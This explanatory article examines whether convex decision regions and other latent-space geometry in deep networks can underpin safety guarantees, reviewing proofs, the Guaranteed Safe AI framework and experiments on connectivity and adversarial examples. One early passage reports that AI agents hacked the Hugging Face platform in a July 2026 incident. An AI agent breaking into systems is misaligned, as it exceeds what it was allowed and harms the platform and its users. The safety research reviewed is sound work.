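# Can the geometry of learned representations support safety guarantees for deep networks?

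## Decision regions, latent spaces and what counts as a safety guarantee

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many numerical steps. It represents the input along the way as lists of numbers, and each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Training tends to place inputs of the same kind near one another, so that classes of objects occupy regions of these spaces and some concepts correspond to directions in them. AI safety researchers have asked whether the shape of these regions could support proofs about a network's behaviour or be used to keep that behaviour within bounds.

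Proofs are of interest because tests cover only finitely many inputs, while a proof about a region covers all of its infinitely many points. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for several months, but users still found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Safety practice in 2026 still depends on observation. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) mentions that researchers relied on transcripts of AI agents' written reasoning to investigate a July 2026 incident in which the agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

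### A network with a two-dimensional latent space

A network consists of layers. A typical layer multiplies a vector x (a list of numbers) by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result, giving σ(Wx + b). A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the numbers in W and b. Each entry of the output is a neuron. A layer's output for a given input is its *activation*, and the space in which its activations lie is its *latent space*. The *encoder* is the part of the network that maps an input to its activation at a chosen layer. Real latent spaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the geometry.

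Suppose a small network labels each message to a help desk as harmless, a threat or a dangerous request. Its encoder turns the message into an activation z = (z₁, z₂), where neither number is negative. The network then scores harmless as 4, threat as z₁ and dangerous request as z₂, and assigns the label with the highest score, with ties going to harmless. It labels a message with activation (1, 3) as harmless and one with activation (5, 1) as a threat.

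A *decision region* is the set of points to which the network gives the same label. In this latent space, the harmless region is the square where z₁ ≤ 4 and z₂ ≤ 4. The network also has a harmless region in input space, which contains every message it labels harmless, but nobody can draw that region.

The condition z₁ ≤ 4 describes a *half-space*, all the points on one side of a flat boundary. A half-space has the general form w·z ≤ c, where w·z stands for w₁z₁ + w₂z₂; here w = (1, 0) and c = 4. A *polytope* is an intersection of finitely many half-spaces. The square needs four, two for the upper limits and two to keep z₁ and z₂ from being negative. Without the last two, the region would be unbounded, but safety papers would still call it a polytope.

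Networks routinely compute half-spaces. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) describes a ReLU neuron as a half-space detector, since its output is positive on one side of a flat boundary and zero on the other. Researchers also define half-spaces in the activations of trained models. In Levine's example, a language model has read "The keys on the table", and a weighted sum of the numbers in its activation predicts a plural subject if the sum exceeds a threshold.

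A set is *convex* if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. In symbols, whenever x and y belong to the set, so does tx + (1 − t)y for every t between 0 and 1. Half-spaces are convex and intersections of convex sets are convex, so every polytope is convex. A union of convex sets, however, may not be convex. If the help desk merges threats and dangerous requests into a single category, *harmful*, the new region is the L-shaped set of points where z₁ > 4 or z₂ > 4. Both (5, 1) and (1, 5) are harmful, but their midpoint, (3, 3), is harmless.

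The *convex hull* of some points is the smallest convex set that contains them. Suppose three test messages have the activations (1, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 3), and all three are labeled harmless. Their convex hull is the triangle with those corners. The harmless region is convex and contains the corners, so it contains the whole triangle. Three evaluations therefore establish the label of infinitely many activations. This inference fails for the L-shaped harmful region, because points between two harmful activations may be harmless.

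The shortcut depends on knowing beforehand that the region is convex. In the toy network, this follows from the formula for the scores. Deeper inside a real network, there is no such formula. Tětková and colleagues point out that networks with many layers can form decision regions of practically any shape, including several disconnected pieces, so expecting convexity there requires some other justification.

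### Gärdenfors's convexity thesis

One such reason comes from cognitive science. Peter Gärdenfors, of Lund University, models human concepts as regions in a *conceptual space*. Its dimensions are qualities such as size or pitch, and the distance between two objects reflects how different people judge them to be. The standard example is colour, whose dimensions are hue, saturation and brightness. According to *Criteria of naturalness in conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors first proposed in 1990 that a property is "natural only if the region is convex". He meant this condition to distinguish properties that people can safely generalise from contrived ones, such as the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it.

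Gärdenfors and co-authors have offered several arguments for the thesis, the simplest of which concerns interpolation. If the region for red is convex, every shade between two red shades is also red, so a learner can generalize the word from a few examples to the shades between them without further instruction. Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016) illustrate this with movement in *Spaces in the Brain*. Under ideal conditions, an agent that has learned to reach three points on a plane can reach any other point on it by interpolating or extrapolating.

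A further argument starts from prototypes. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people treat some members of a category as more typical than others, a robin being a better example of a bird than a penguin. A learner could average a handful of examples into a prototype for each category, remember only the prototypes, and assign each new object to the nearest one. This rule divides the space into cells, a pattern known as a Voronoi tessellation, and under ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance the cells are always convex. The proof takes two lines. A point z is at least as close to prototype p as to prototype q when |z − p|² ≤ |z − q|². Expanding both sides and cancelling |z|² leaves

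2(q − p)·z ≤ |q|² − |p|²,

which is a half-space. The cell of p is the intersection of one such half-space for each rival prototype, and so it is a polytope. The help-desk network turns out to be a nearest-prototype classifier in disguise. With prototypes at (2, 2) for harmless, (6, 2) for threat and (2, 6) for dangerous request, the inequality between the first two becomes 8z₁ ≤ 32, or z₁ ≤ 4, and the other boundaries come out right as well.

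Warglien and Gärdenfors (2011), in *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds*, add an argument from communication. They treat a conversation as a map that carries one person's state of mind, through words, to another's and back. If concepts are convex, closed and bounded, and the map sends nearby points to nearby points, then a fixed-point theorem ensures that the exchange leaves some state unchanged. At that point both speakers believe they understand each other, although Warglien and Gärdenfors acknowledge that the two may still mean different things.

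Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, argues that none of the reasons given for convexity is compelling. Typicality effects and economy of memory require only that a region be *star-shaped*, meaning that it contains the line segment from one central point to each of its members. Whether the cells are convex also depends on how distance is measured. Gärdenfors and Williams, in *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*, themselves note that under Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences along each dimension, the cells are star-shaped but need not be convex. Human similarity judgements may fall between Manhattan and Euclidean distance. Hernández-Conde cites an experiment in which the best-fitting exponent in the distance formula was 1.7, compared with 1 for Manhattan distance and 2 for Euclidean. Even in Euclidean space, cells can fail to be convex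 if distances from different prototypes are weighted unequally. For example, someone who has met hundreds of dogs and few foxes may count distance from the fox prototype more heavily, which curves the boundary between the two categories.

The evidence is also narrow. Most of it concerns single perceptual domains such as colour, and *Criteria of naturalness in conceptual spaces* notes that these are not the primary examples of natural concepts. Linguists still take the thesis seriously as a hypothesis about word meanings. In *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) include convexity among the properties they try to explain by ease of learning.

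The difference between star-shaped and convex regions matters more for safety than it does in psychology. The L-shaped harmful region is star-shaped around (5, 5) and could serve as a category with a typical member, but finding that a shape's corners lie in the region would not show that its interior does too. A latent space also differs from a conceptual space because its distances come from training rather than human judgements of similarity. The thesis therefore gives a reason to look for convex regions in networks, as Tětková and colleagues did when they set out to measure convexity layer by layer, but it does not justify assuming that the regions are convex.

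### The four parts of a guarantee

Lenka Tětková, quoted by Jensen (2025) in an article for the Technical University of Denmark, hopes that the geometry shared by human and machine concepts will help build trust in AI in fields such as healthcare. A guarantee is narrower than trust, and judging one requires examining four parts of it.

The *specification* is a precise statement of what must hold. In the toy example, it is that every activation inside the triangle gets the label harmless. The cases covered are all points of the triangle, including any that no actual message produces. The assumptions include that nobody changes the network's weights and that the computer's rounding errors are too small to matter. A *certificate* is a proof that the specification holds under the stated assumptions.

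The remaining part of a guarantee is its strength. A worst-case guarantee holds for every case it covers, while a probabilistic one puts an upper limit on the chance of failure, usually for cases drawn from a stated distribution. Many guarantees about latent spaces are conditional on a trained encoder or classifier having captured the intended concept. This condition is technically another assumption, but it deserves separate mention because these guarantees depend on it so heavily.

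Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework called Guaranteed Safe AI. It requires a *safety specification*, a *world model* that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a *verifier* that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They observe that without a world model, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, though the concern is often with outcomes.

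They rank the options for each component on a scale. Verifiers range from Level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to Level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). Ad hoc testing is at Level 1, and automated searches for failures are at Levels 4 and 5. Level 9 requires a *sound* bound, one that the true probability of failure never exceeds. Only Levels 8 to 10 count as strong. Specifications range from Level 0 to Level 7. At Level 4, the specification is written in logic but relies on uninterpreted neural components to connect human concepts with physical states. A learned region in latent space belongs roughly at this level because its meaning comes from training, even though the inequalities that define it are exact. A Level 9 proof can therefore rely on a Level 4 specification, and the proof's precision doesn't improve the specification.

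Errors in the world model weaken a guarantee by a calculable amount. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a system with a valid proof of safety over n steps and a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is about 37 per cent.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" as a research goal and allows for guarantees that hold with a known probability. Proofs are also becoming easier to obtain, since AI systems now contribute to mathematical discovery and, as Levine notes, often provide machine-checkable proofs with their results. This makes it more important to choose the right statement to prove. Levine imagines a proving tool that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker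 statement than the mathematician intended.

### Five steps from geometry to safety

An argument from a region in latent space to a claim about safety requires five steps, and its conclusion is only as strong as the weakest step. A worst-case proof about a region therefore gives only a conditional guarantee of safety if the region's meaning depends on a learned encoder.

1. The region must match the intended meaning. In the toy network, a politely worded request for help with a poisoning might land at (1, 1), well inside the harmless square. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, uses the term "requirement gap" for a mismatch between a stated requirement and what people wanted. Optimisation can widen such a gap. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for harm may track human judgement well in normal situations and come apart from it once a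 system optimises against it.

2. The check over the region must be sound. Sampling points between two harmless activations and finding them all harmless is evidence, but a thin sliver of another label could lie between the samples. A sound check accounts for every point, either by a proof such as the one for the triangle or by a bound on what the samples could have missed.

3. The result must carry over to real inputs. People send messages, not activations, and one changed word could move a message from (1, 3) to (5, 3). The *margin* of the first point, its distance to the nearest boundary of its decision region, is 1. Turning that number into a statement about messages requires a limit on how much the encoder can stretch distances, known as a *Lipschitz constant*. It also matters whether real inputs land in the certified region at all, because a proof about activations that never occur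 protects nobody.

4. The result must carry over to behaviour. A correct label prevents no harm if the rest of the system ignores it, or if harm arises through a route that the label does not cover. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* describes a "model gap" between the world and any formal description of it, and makes the argument that formalisation can narrow this gap but cannot certify it closed, because the description used in the proof is itself a model. The argument leaves room for exceptions where people explicitly bound both their intent and the part of the world that counts. Dalrymple and colleagues had answered a related objection by saying that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

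5. The guarantee must survive change. Further training moves activations, and new kinds of input may fall where no one looked. The surroundings can change in response to the system as well. Dalrymple and colleagues give the case of a self-driving car with a million safe miles behind it, whose record becomes a poor guide once human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around such cars. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) turns this concern against Guaranteed Safe AI itself: the framework verifies a fixed pairing of a policy with a world model, and an agent that goes on interacting with its environment may still settle into a stable pattern of misaligned behaviour.

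## Convex regions at the final layer, and what they leave open about inputs

The harmless region of the help-desk network was convex because of the formula for its scores. Most classifiers and language models compute their scores with the same kind of formula, so their decision regions are also convex in the last latent space, whose activations feed directly into the scores. This is an exact theorem, but it concerns activations. The encoder maps inputs to activations, and the set of inputs it maps into a convex region can be bent, stretched or split into pieces.

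### The convexity theorem

Consider a network that chooses among m labels. Its last layer computes a score for each label k from the activation z,

sₖ(z) = wₖ·z + bₖ,

where wₖ is the label's weight vector and the number bₖ is its bias. A function called *softmax* then turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ(z) = exp(sₖ(z)) / (exp(s₁(z)) + … + exp(sₘ(z))).

The network picks the label with the highest probability. Convexity follows in three steps.

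1. All labels share the same denominator, and the exponential function is increasing. The label with the highest probability is therefore the label with the highest score, and softmax can be ignored.

2. Label k beats label j where wₖ·z + bₖ > wⱼ·z + bⱼ. Rearranging gives (wⱼ − wₖ)·z < bₖ − bⱼ, which is a half-space without its boundary. On the boundary the two labels tie.

3. Label k wins where it beats all of its m − 1 rivals. Its region is the intersection of m − 1 half-spaces, so it is a polytope and therefore convex.

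Tětková and colleagues prove the same result by interpolation. Every score changes at a constant rate along a straight segment, so a label that has the highest score at both ends also has it everywhere in between.

In a language model, the labels are *tokens*, the words and pieces of words it builds text from, and each token has its own region. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) plot a flat slice through the last latent space of Qwen-2 0.5B, a small language model. The slice passes through the activations for "The quick brown fox", "https://" and "In a distant future", which lie in the regions for "jumps", "www" and a comma, respectively.

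The proof does not use training, data or accuracy, so the theorem holds for bad networks as well as good ones. Tětková and colleagues examined two versions of the image model data2vec. One had learned only from unlabelled images before they fitted a final layer to it, and classified 47 per cent of validation images correctly. The other had also trained on labels throughout, and reached 84 per cent. Both have perfectly convex regions at the final layer. So does an untrained network in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026), which gave the same label to all 10,000 test images.

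Networks that are easy to fool also have convex regions at the final layer. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied a classifier that labels 95 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to zero when an attacker may change every pixel value by about 3 per cent of its range. Inputs altered in this way, called *adversarial examples*, look unchanged to people but receive a different label. Since accurate, untrained and easily fooled networks all have convex regions at the final layer, this property does not distinguish safe networks from unsafe ones.

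### Outputs that can never be chosen

The geometry of the last layer can rule out some outputs. If there are no biases and a label's weight vector lies strictly inside the convex hull of the other labels' weight vectors, then it is a weighted average of those vectors. For any activation, the label's score is therefore the same weighted average of the other labels' scores. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the label can never score higher than all the others.

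If four labels A, B, C and D have weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, 0), their scores at an activation (z₁, z₂) are z₁, z₂, −z₁ − z₂ and 0. The scores of A, B and C add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all three are zero. D therefore never has the highest score except at the origin, where all four labels tie. The region where D scores strictly highest is the intersection of the half-spaces z₁ < 0, z₂ < 0 and z₁ + z₂ > 0, which is empty.

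This guarantee is unusually strong because it covers the whole latent space, so it holds for every input, including adversarial ones, and requires no assumption about the encoder. But it depends on the biases. If D has a bias of 1, it has the highest score inside the triangle with corners (1, 1), (1, −2) and (−2, 1).

It also depends on how the system uses the scores. Many language models draw a token at random according to the probabilities, so they do not always output the top one. At the activation (1, 0), softmax gives A 53 per cent and D about 20 per cent. D reaches its maximum of 25 per cent at the origin. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proved the general result for language models and noted that the probability of a token inside the hull approaches one divided by the number of tokens as the activation shrinks to zero.

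Demeter and colleagues found the effect in small language models. To see whether it matters in practice, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models for tokens that can never be the top choice. For most tokens, a fast search found an activation at which the token is the top choice. For the rest, they used a linear programme, a standard method for optimising under linear inequalities, to look for the largest ball that fits inside the token's region. If no ball fits, the token can never be the top choice. Their test accounts for biases and restricts each coordinate of the activation to between −100 and 100.

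None of the seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had such a token. Thirteen of the 143 translation models did, all from a single family. Most of the tokens were fragments or garbled characters, and only two were recognisable word stems: "erecti" in a Bulgarian–English model and most of the Russian word for "preliminary" in an English–Russian one.

These models are old, but later work supports the same conclusion. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the code of Grivas and colleagues to two more language models and found no token that could not be the top choice. Part of the reason is that a token can be the top choice if its weight vector is a corner of the convex hull, and even in two dimensions any number of vectors can all be corners if they lie on a circle. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues,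 2026) adds that in high dimensions, random points tend to be corners of their own hull even when they greatly outnumber the dimensions. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) concludes that having far fewer dimensions than tokens restricts the probabilities a model can express but does not by itself restrict its top choices.

Seven tokens have 5,040 possible complete rankings, but Finlayson and colleagues give an example of a random three-dimensional final layer that can produce only 352 of them. For real vocabularies, the share is tiny. They propose using this limit to identify models. If someone publishes what they say are the stolen weights of a private model, a linear programme can check whether those weights could have produced rankings obtained from the original. If they could not, the weights are not the original's. Finding that weights could produce a ranking is weaker evidence of how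 the model behaves, because the final layer may allow a ranking that the encoder never triggers.

Such proofs apply to one exact set of weights. Finlayson and colleagues took 100 full rankings from Pythia 70M, a small language model, then trained the model for one more step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. The updated model could not produce any of the 100 rankings.

Meyer and colleagues prove a limit on which whole token sequences a model can produce. A computer stores numbers with finite precision, so a model can distinguish only finitely many prompts of a given length. If it always picks the top token, it can produce at most one output for each prompt. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so prompts of a fixed length can't produce most long sequences. This does little to help exclude harmful text, because the counting argument doesn't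 identify the unreachable sequences, and a harmful instruction can be short and have many paraphrases.

The same difficulty arises with a single forbidden token. If a developer ensures that the name of a poison can never be the model's top choice, the model may still produce it by sampling. Even if the developer removes the token altogether, the model can spell the name from smaller pieces, use a synonym or describe the substance. Grivas and colleagues expected little damage to translations for much the same reason, since the models could use other tokens in place of the lost ones. Banning a label has a similar problem, because a help-desk classifier that can never output "threat" still receives threats and assigns them other labels.

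### Convex regions can be thin

A region can be convex and still offer little robustness, because robustness depends on distance to the region's boundary. For example, the slab of all points (x₁, x₂) with 0 < x₁ < 0.01 is an intersection of two half-spaces, so it is convex, and it extends without limit in the x₂ direction. Any test that checks points between two members of the slab will succeed. Yet from any point in the slab, changing x₁ by 0.005 toward the nearest face is enough to leave it.

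An ordinary final layer can produce this region. If three labels have scores −x₁, 0 and x₁ − 0.01, the second label has the highest score exactly on the slab. The convexity theorem does not rule out such a layer in a trained network.

A non-convex region, on the other hand, can contain points far from its boundary. The L-shaped harmful region of the help-desk network contains the point (100, 100), which is about 136 units from the nearest harmless activation. This point is much more robust to small disturbances than any point in the slab.

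### Decision regions in input space

A label's region in input space consists of all the inputs that the encoder maps into the label's polytope. Even a simple encoder can make this region non-convex. Let the input be a single number x and the encoder be z = |x|, which two ReLU neurons can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose the network labels an input "large" when z > 1. The region for "large" is a half-line in latent space, which is convex, but in input space it has two separate pieces, x < −1 and x > 1.

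With two inputs and the encoder z = |x₁| + |x₂|, the same rule selects everything outside a diamond around the origin. This region is not convex, since the segment from (2, 0) to (−2, 0) passes through the diamond. It is *connected*, meaning that a continuous path inside it joins any two of its points. But it is not *simply connected*, which also requires that every loop inside the region can shrink to a point without leaving it. A loop around the diamond cannot shrink to a point without crossing the diamond.

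Some networks cannot split a region. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that every decision region in input space is connected under three conditions:

- No hidden layer has more neurons than the layer before it, so none is wider than the input.
- Every hidden layer's weight matrix has full rank, which means that it discards no more dimensions than the layer's width requires.
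- The activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, meets this condition.

The proof starts from the convex polytope in the last latent space, which is connected, and works back towards the input. Under these conditions, undoing a layer keeps a connected set connected. The argument fails for ordinary ReLU. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with two inputs and two neurons in every layer where a region has two pieces. The argument also fails if a layer is wider than the input. In an experiment with two-dimensional data, a hidden layer of two leaky-ReLU neurons produced only connected regions, while three neurons were enough to produce disconnected ones.

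Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, found that if no layer is wider than the input, every piece of every decision region extends to infinity, including in networks with ordinary ReLU. A narrow network that labels some inputs "safe" must therefore give the same label to inputs arbitrarily far from its training data, although these may fall outside the range of values that real inputs can take.

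Forcing a network's decision regions to be connected can make it misclassify inputs with high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues rotated an image of the digit 1 and trained a network to separate two classes of rotations. The red class contained rotations of up to 5 degrees in either direction, and the blue class contained rotations of 15 to 20 degrees in either direction. The correct blue region thus has two pieces with red between them. The network met the conditions of the theorem, so its blue region had to be connected, and it classified all the training images correctly. The researchers found a path between the two blue pieces that ran through images resembling red ones, and the network labelled all the sampled images along it blue with high confidence.

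Extra width allows disconnected regions but does not guarantee them, so we need experiments to find out whether large networks have them. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) tested CaffeNet, an early classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. Their algorithm starts with the straight line between two inputs that share a label. If the line leaves that label's region, the algorithm moves the midpoint back inside by the smallest change it can find, then repeats the process on each half.

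The algorithm found a path for all 3,000 pairs tested: 1,000 pairs of ordinary images, 1,000 in which one image was an adversarial example, and 1,000 in which one was random noise altered to obtain the label. But the regions were not convex. A random mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80 per cent of the time, and mixtures of five or more usually lost it.

Swaminathan and Akgün extended this work from paths to loops, using more recent networks. They joined four images with the same label into a loop, using the method of Fawzi and colleagues, and tried to fill the loop with a surface of images that also had the label. Their program covers the loop with a mesh of four-sided patches. If a patch contains images with another label, the program divides it into four and moves any new corner with the wrong label back into the label's region. It accepts a patch once every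 image on a grid across it has the right label, or once the patch has four correctly labelled corners and a diameter of at most half a grey level per pixel, on a scale of 256 levels.

Swaminathan and Akgün tested 1,000 loops on each of six ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, ConvNeXt-Tiny, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The program filled all 6,000. The share of loops it could fill with the simplest surface, without subdivision, ranged from 6.5 per cent in DenseNet-121 to 41.5 per cent in Swin-T. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the program filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in untrained ones. Final-layer convexity does not capture this difference. The comparison is imperfect because they had to adjust the untrained networks' scores to make those networks predict more than one label.

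The results are evidence that the regions are simply connected, but they don't prove it. In tests on an artificial region with a known hole, the program correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole when its radius was half a grey level or more, but it missed holes half that size. A denser check of two completed surfaces found the wrong label at six of 8,450 points. The program also checked only a sample of loops, so a region could have a hole that none of them surrounds.

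### Adversarial examples near connected regions

An image can still lie very close to a boundary. For example, two labels could occupy interlocking combs in a plane, with teeth 0.01 wide. Each comb is connected and has no holes, but every point on a tooth between two teeth of the other comb is within 0.005 of the other label. The path and loop experiments would succeed on both combs because they test only whether a route exists, not how much space surrounds it.

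A network's vulnerability also depends on the direction in which an image is changed. Fawzi and colleagues examined the boundary near ordinary images in two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. It was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, and the curved directions were largely the same for different images. They then projected changes to images onto the 200 most curved directions, out of 3,072 dimensions. In one network, adversarial changes kept 64 per cent of their length, compared with 25 per cent for random noise and 10 per cent for the difference between two images. Moving from one image towards another thus largely avoids the directions in which the network is most vulnerable. This helps to explain how a long, nearly straight path can stay inside a region when a small step sideways would leave it.

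Salvatore and colleagues propose a more general explanation, that each class takes up nearly all the dimensions of image space. They started from random noise, adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90 per cent confidence, and repeated this many times. They then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images spread across. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, the estimate was about 3,060 out of 3,072, whereas photographs of a single class spread across only about 10 by the same measure. For an ImageNet classifier, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every point, so any image is near images that the network assigns to every other class.

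In tests on 18 networks with different levels of resistance to attack, the more resistant networks had class regions of lower dimension, and these regions lay further from random starting points. The two measurements are not fully independent, because when a region lies close to the noise where the search begins, the search ends after a short move and the resulting images keep most of the noise's spread. The correlation between dimension and resistance also leaves open whether lowering the dimension would itself make a network robust. Even the most resistant networks had class regions of about 250 dimensions, and most images sampled from those regions still looked like noise to people.

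Salvatore and colleagues expect language models to have the same problem. They suggest that for any given next token, there are probably exponentially many gibberish prompts that make a model likely to produce it.

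## Measured convexity in hidden layers and what it predicts

The convexity theorem covers only the last latent space. In earlier layers a decision region can take almost any shape, so researchers have to measure how convex it is. Tětková and colleagues devised two scores for this, releasing their first results in 2023 and publishing the paper in *Nature Communications* in July 2025. A high score might help a safety argument as evidence that a region contains no pockets of another label, or that the network will do well on new data. The measurements lend some support to both uses, but much less than a guarantee requires.

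### Two convexity scores

Tětková and colleagues studied networks after *pretraining*, a long first phase of training on general data without task labels. They compared each network with a *fine-tuned* version, trained further on labelled examples of one task. A network trained without labels has no decision regions, so they froze its encoder and fitted a linear layer on top to create them. Each class then consists of all inputs the network assigns to it, correctly or not.

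They compute the *Euclidean score* of a class at a chosen layer in four steps:

1. Run the inputs of the class through the encoder and collect their activations at that layer.
2. Draw random pairs of these activations.
3. Place ten evenly spaced points on the straight segment between the two activations of each pair, and run every point through the remaining layers.
4. Count the share of the ten points that keep the label, and average this share over all pairs.

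The L-shaped harmful region of the help-desk network contains the points (5, 1) and (1, 5). Of ten evenly spaced points between them, the two nearest each end are harmful and the six in the middle are harmless, so the pair scores 0.4.

The *graph score* suits activations that lie along a curved surface, where a straight segment between two points would leave the data. It links every activation in the dataset to its ten nearest neighbours. The score for two activations of the same class is the share of intermediate points on the shortest route between them, along these links, that belong to that class. A pair with a direct link scores 1, and a pair with no route between them scores 0.

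The two scores can disagree. Suppose all the harmless messages lie near (1, 1), while harmful messages densely fill both arms of the L. The shortest route from (5, 1) to (1, 5) runs round the corner through harmful messages only, so the graph score for this pair is 1. Conversely, a convex region can have a low graph score if its data form separate clumps that connect only through another class. Across classes, the correlation between the two scores was 0.57.

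For safety, the scores differ mainly in which points they cover. The Euclidean score includes points between the data, including some that real inputs may never produce. Every point on a graph route is the activation of a real input, so the graph score cannot detect a region with a different label where there are no data.

### Changes of coordinates

Two networks can compute the same outputs with different latent coordinates, because one layer can rotate or stretch its activations and the next layer can reverse the change. A measure that depends on the coordinates therefore partly reflects this arbitrary choice.

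Tětková and colleagues prove that convexity in the ordinary sense survives any invertible affine map, f(z) = Az + b. The reason is that

f(tx + (1 − t)y) = t f(x) + (1 − t) f(y),

so the map carries straight segments onto straight segments. The graph score survives a smaller group of changes: *isometries*, which preserve all distances (rotations, reflections and shifts), and scaling by the same factor in every direction. These leave each point's nearest neighbours and all the shortest routes as they were.

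Stretching a single axis can change the graph score. The point (0, 0) is closer to (1, 0) than to (0, 2), but after multiplying the first coordinate by ten it is closer to (0, 2). In a ReLU network, multiplying one neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten stretches an axis in this way without changing the network's outputs. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore have different graph scores.

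A nonlinear change of coordinates can destroy ordinary convexity as well. The triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) is convex. If a layer cubes both coordinates and the next layer undoes this by taking cube roots, the network's outputs stay the same, but the last two corners move to (8, 0) and (0, 8). Their midpoint (4, 4) comes from (1.59, 1.59), which lies outside the original triangle, so the transformed region is not convex.

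### Scores across layers and domains

The 2023 preprint covers five domains. In the table, the random baseline is the graph score for randomly assigned labels, about 1/C for C classes. The last two columns give accuracy with only a new final layer and accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Domain | Model | Task | Classes | Random baseline | Final layer only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | data2vec | ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 0.1% | 46.8% | 83.6% |
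| Human activity | ResNet for wrist sensors | Levels of physical activity | 4 | 25% | 72.2% | 77.0% |
| Audio | wav2vec 2.0 | Spoken digits | 10 | 10% | 64% | 99.9% |
| Text | RoBERTa | Topics of newsgroup posts | 20 | 5% | 60% | 68.9% |
| Medical images | I-JEPA | Types of blood cell | 8 | 12.5% | 85.3% | 93.5% |

These models are small by the standards of 2026, and none of them generates text as a chatbot does. In all five domains, the scores were well above the baseline, generally rose from early to late layers, and were generally higher after fine-tuning. In the pretrained activity model, for example, the Euclidean score rose from about 80 per cent at the first measured layer to 100 per cent at the last.

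The theorem accounts for part of this rise, because the Euclidean score must reach 100 per cent at the final layer regardless of training. The graph score need not reach 100 per cent, and in some models it stayed considerably below that even at the last layer. Tětková and colleagues suspect that some regions in the activity data contain several disconnected clumps.

The baseline is also easy to beat. Random labels are unrelated to the positions of the activations, so any labelling in which neighbours tend to agree will exceed 1/C. The baseline is mainly useful for comparing scores across different numbers of classes. A score of 60 per cent is more impressive with 1,000 classes than with four, and Tětková and colleagues put scores on one scale by computing (score − 1/C) / (1 − 1/C). With four classes, 60 per cent becomes 47 per cent.

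### Convexity and later accuracy

Gärdenfors's thesis suggests that a learner should pick up convex concepts more easily. To test this, Tětková and colleagues compared the convexity of each class in the pretrained network with the share of its examples that the fine-tuned network labelled correctly. In the preprint, the correlation was 0.22 ± 0.06 for the graph score and 0.24 ± 0.06 for the Euclidean score. In the supplement to the journal paper, the correlation for the graph score, averaged over all layers, was 0.265 across the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

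Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that a straight line explains. For differences in accuracy between classes, that share is about 5 and 6 per cent with the preprint's correlations and 7 per cent with the correlation of 0.265. If convexity and later accuracy both followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.265 would mean that the more convex of two random classes also had the higher later accuracy about 59 times in 100. This association is too weak to predict the result for a particular class, although Jensen, in the university's announcement, presents it as a general rule that more convex regions lead to better learning.

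The supplement also reports how well a straight line fits the last-layer scores in each domain. The figure is R², the share of variance explained:

| Domain | R² | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.072 | 92.8% |
| Human activity | 0.690 | 31.0% |
| Text | 0.121 | 87.9% |
| Audio | 0.008 | 99.2% |
| Medical images | 0.183 | 81.7% |
| All domains together | 0.268 | 73.2% |

The high figure for human activity, 0.690, is weak evidence because the task has only four classes, and a straight line through four random points explains a third of their variance on average. The image result is small but much more reliable because it comes from 1,000 classes.

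The combined figure of 0.268, which includes 50 of the image classes, is hard to interpret because it mixes differences between classes with differences between domains. Convexity scores depend on the number of classes and the amount of data, and the preprint warns against comparing them across domains. If a domain with low scores also has a hard task, the combined fit improves even when convexity predicts nothing within either domain.

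The correlation also does not establish that convexity improves accuracy. Some classes may look more uniform than others, which would make them both easier to learn and more convex. The experiments compare classes within given networks, but do not change a class's convexity to test whether its accuracy changes.

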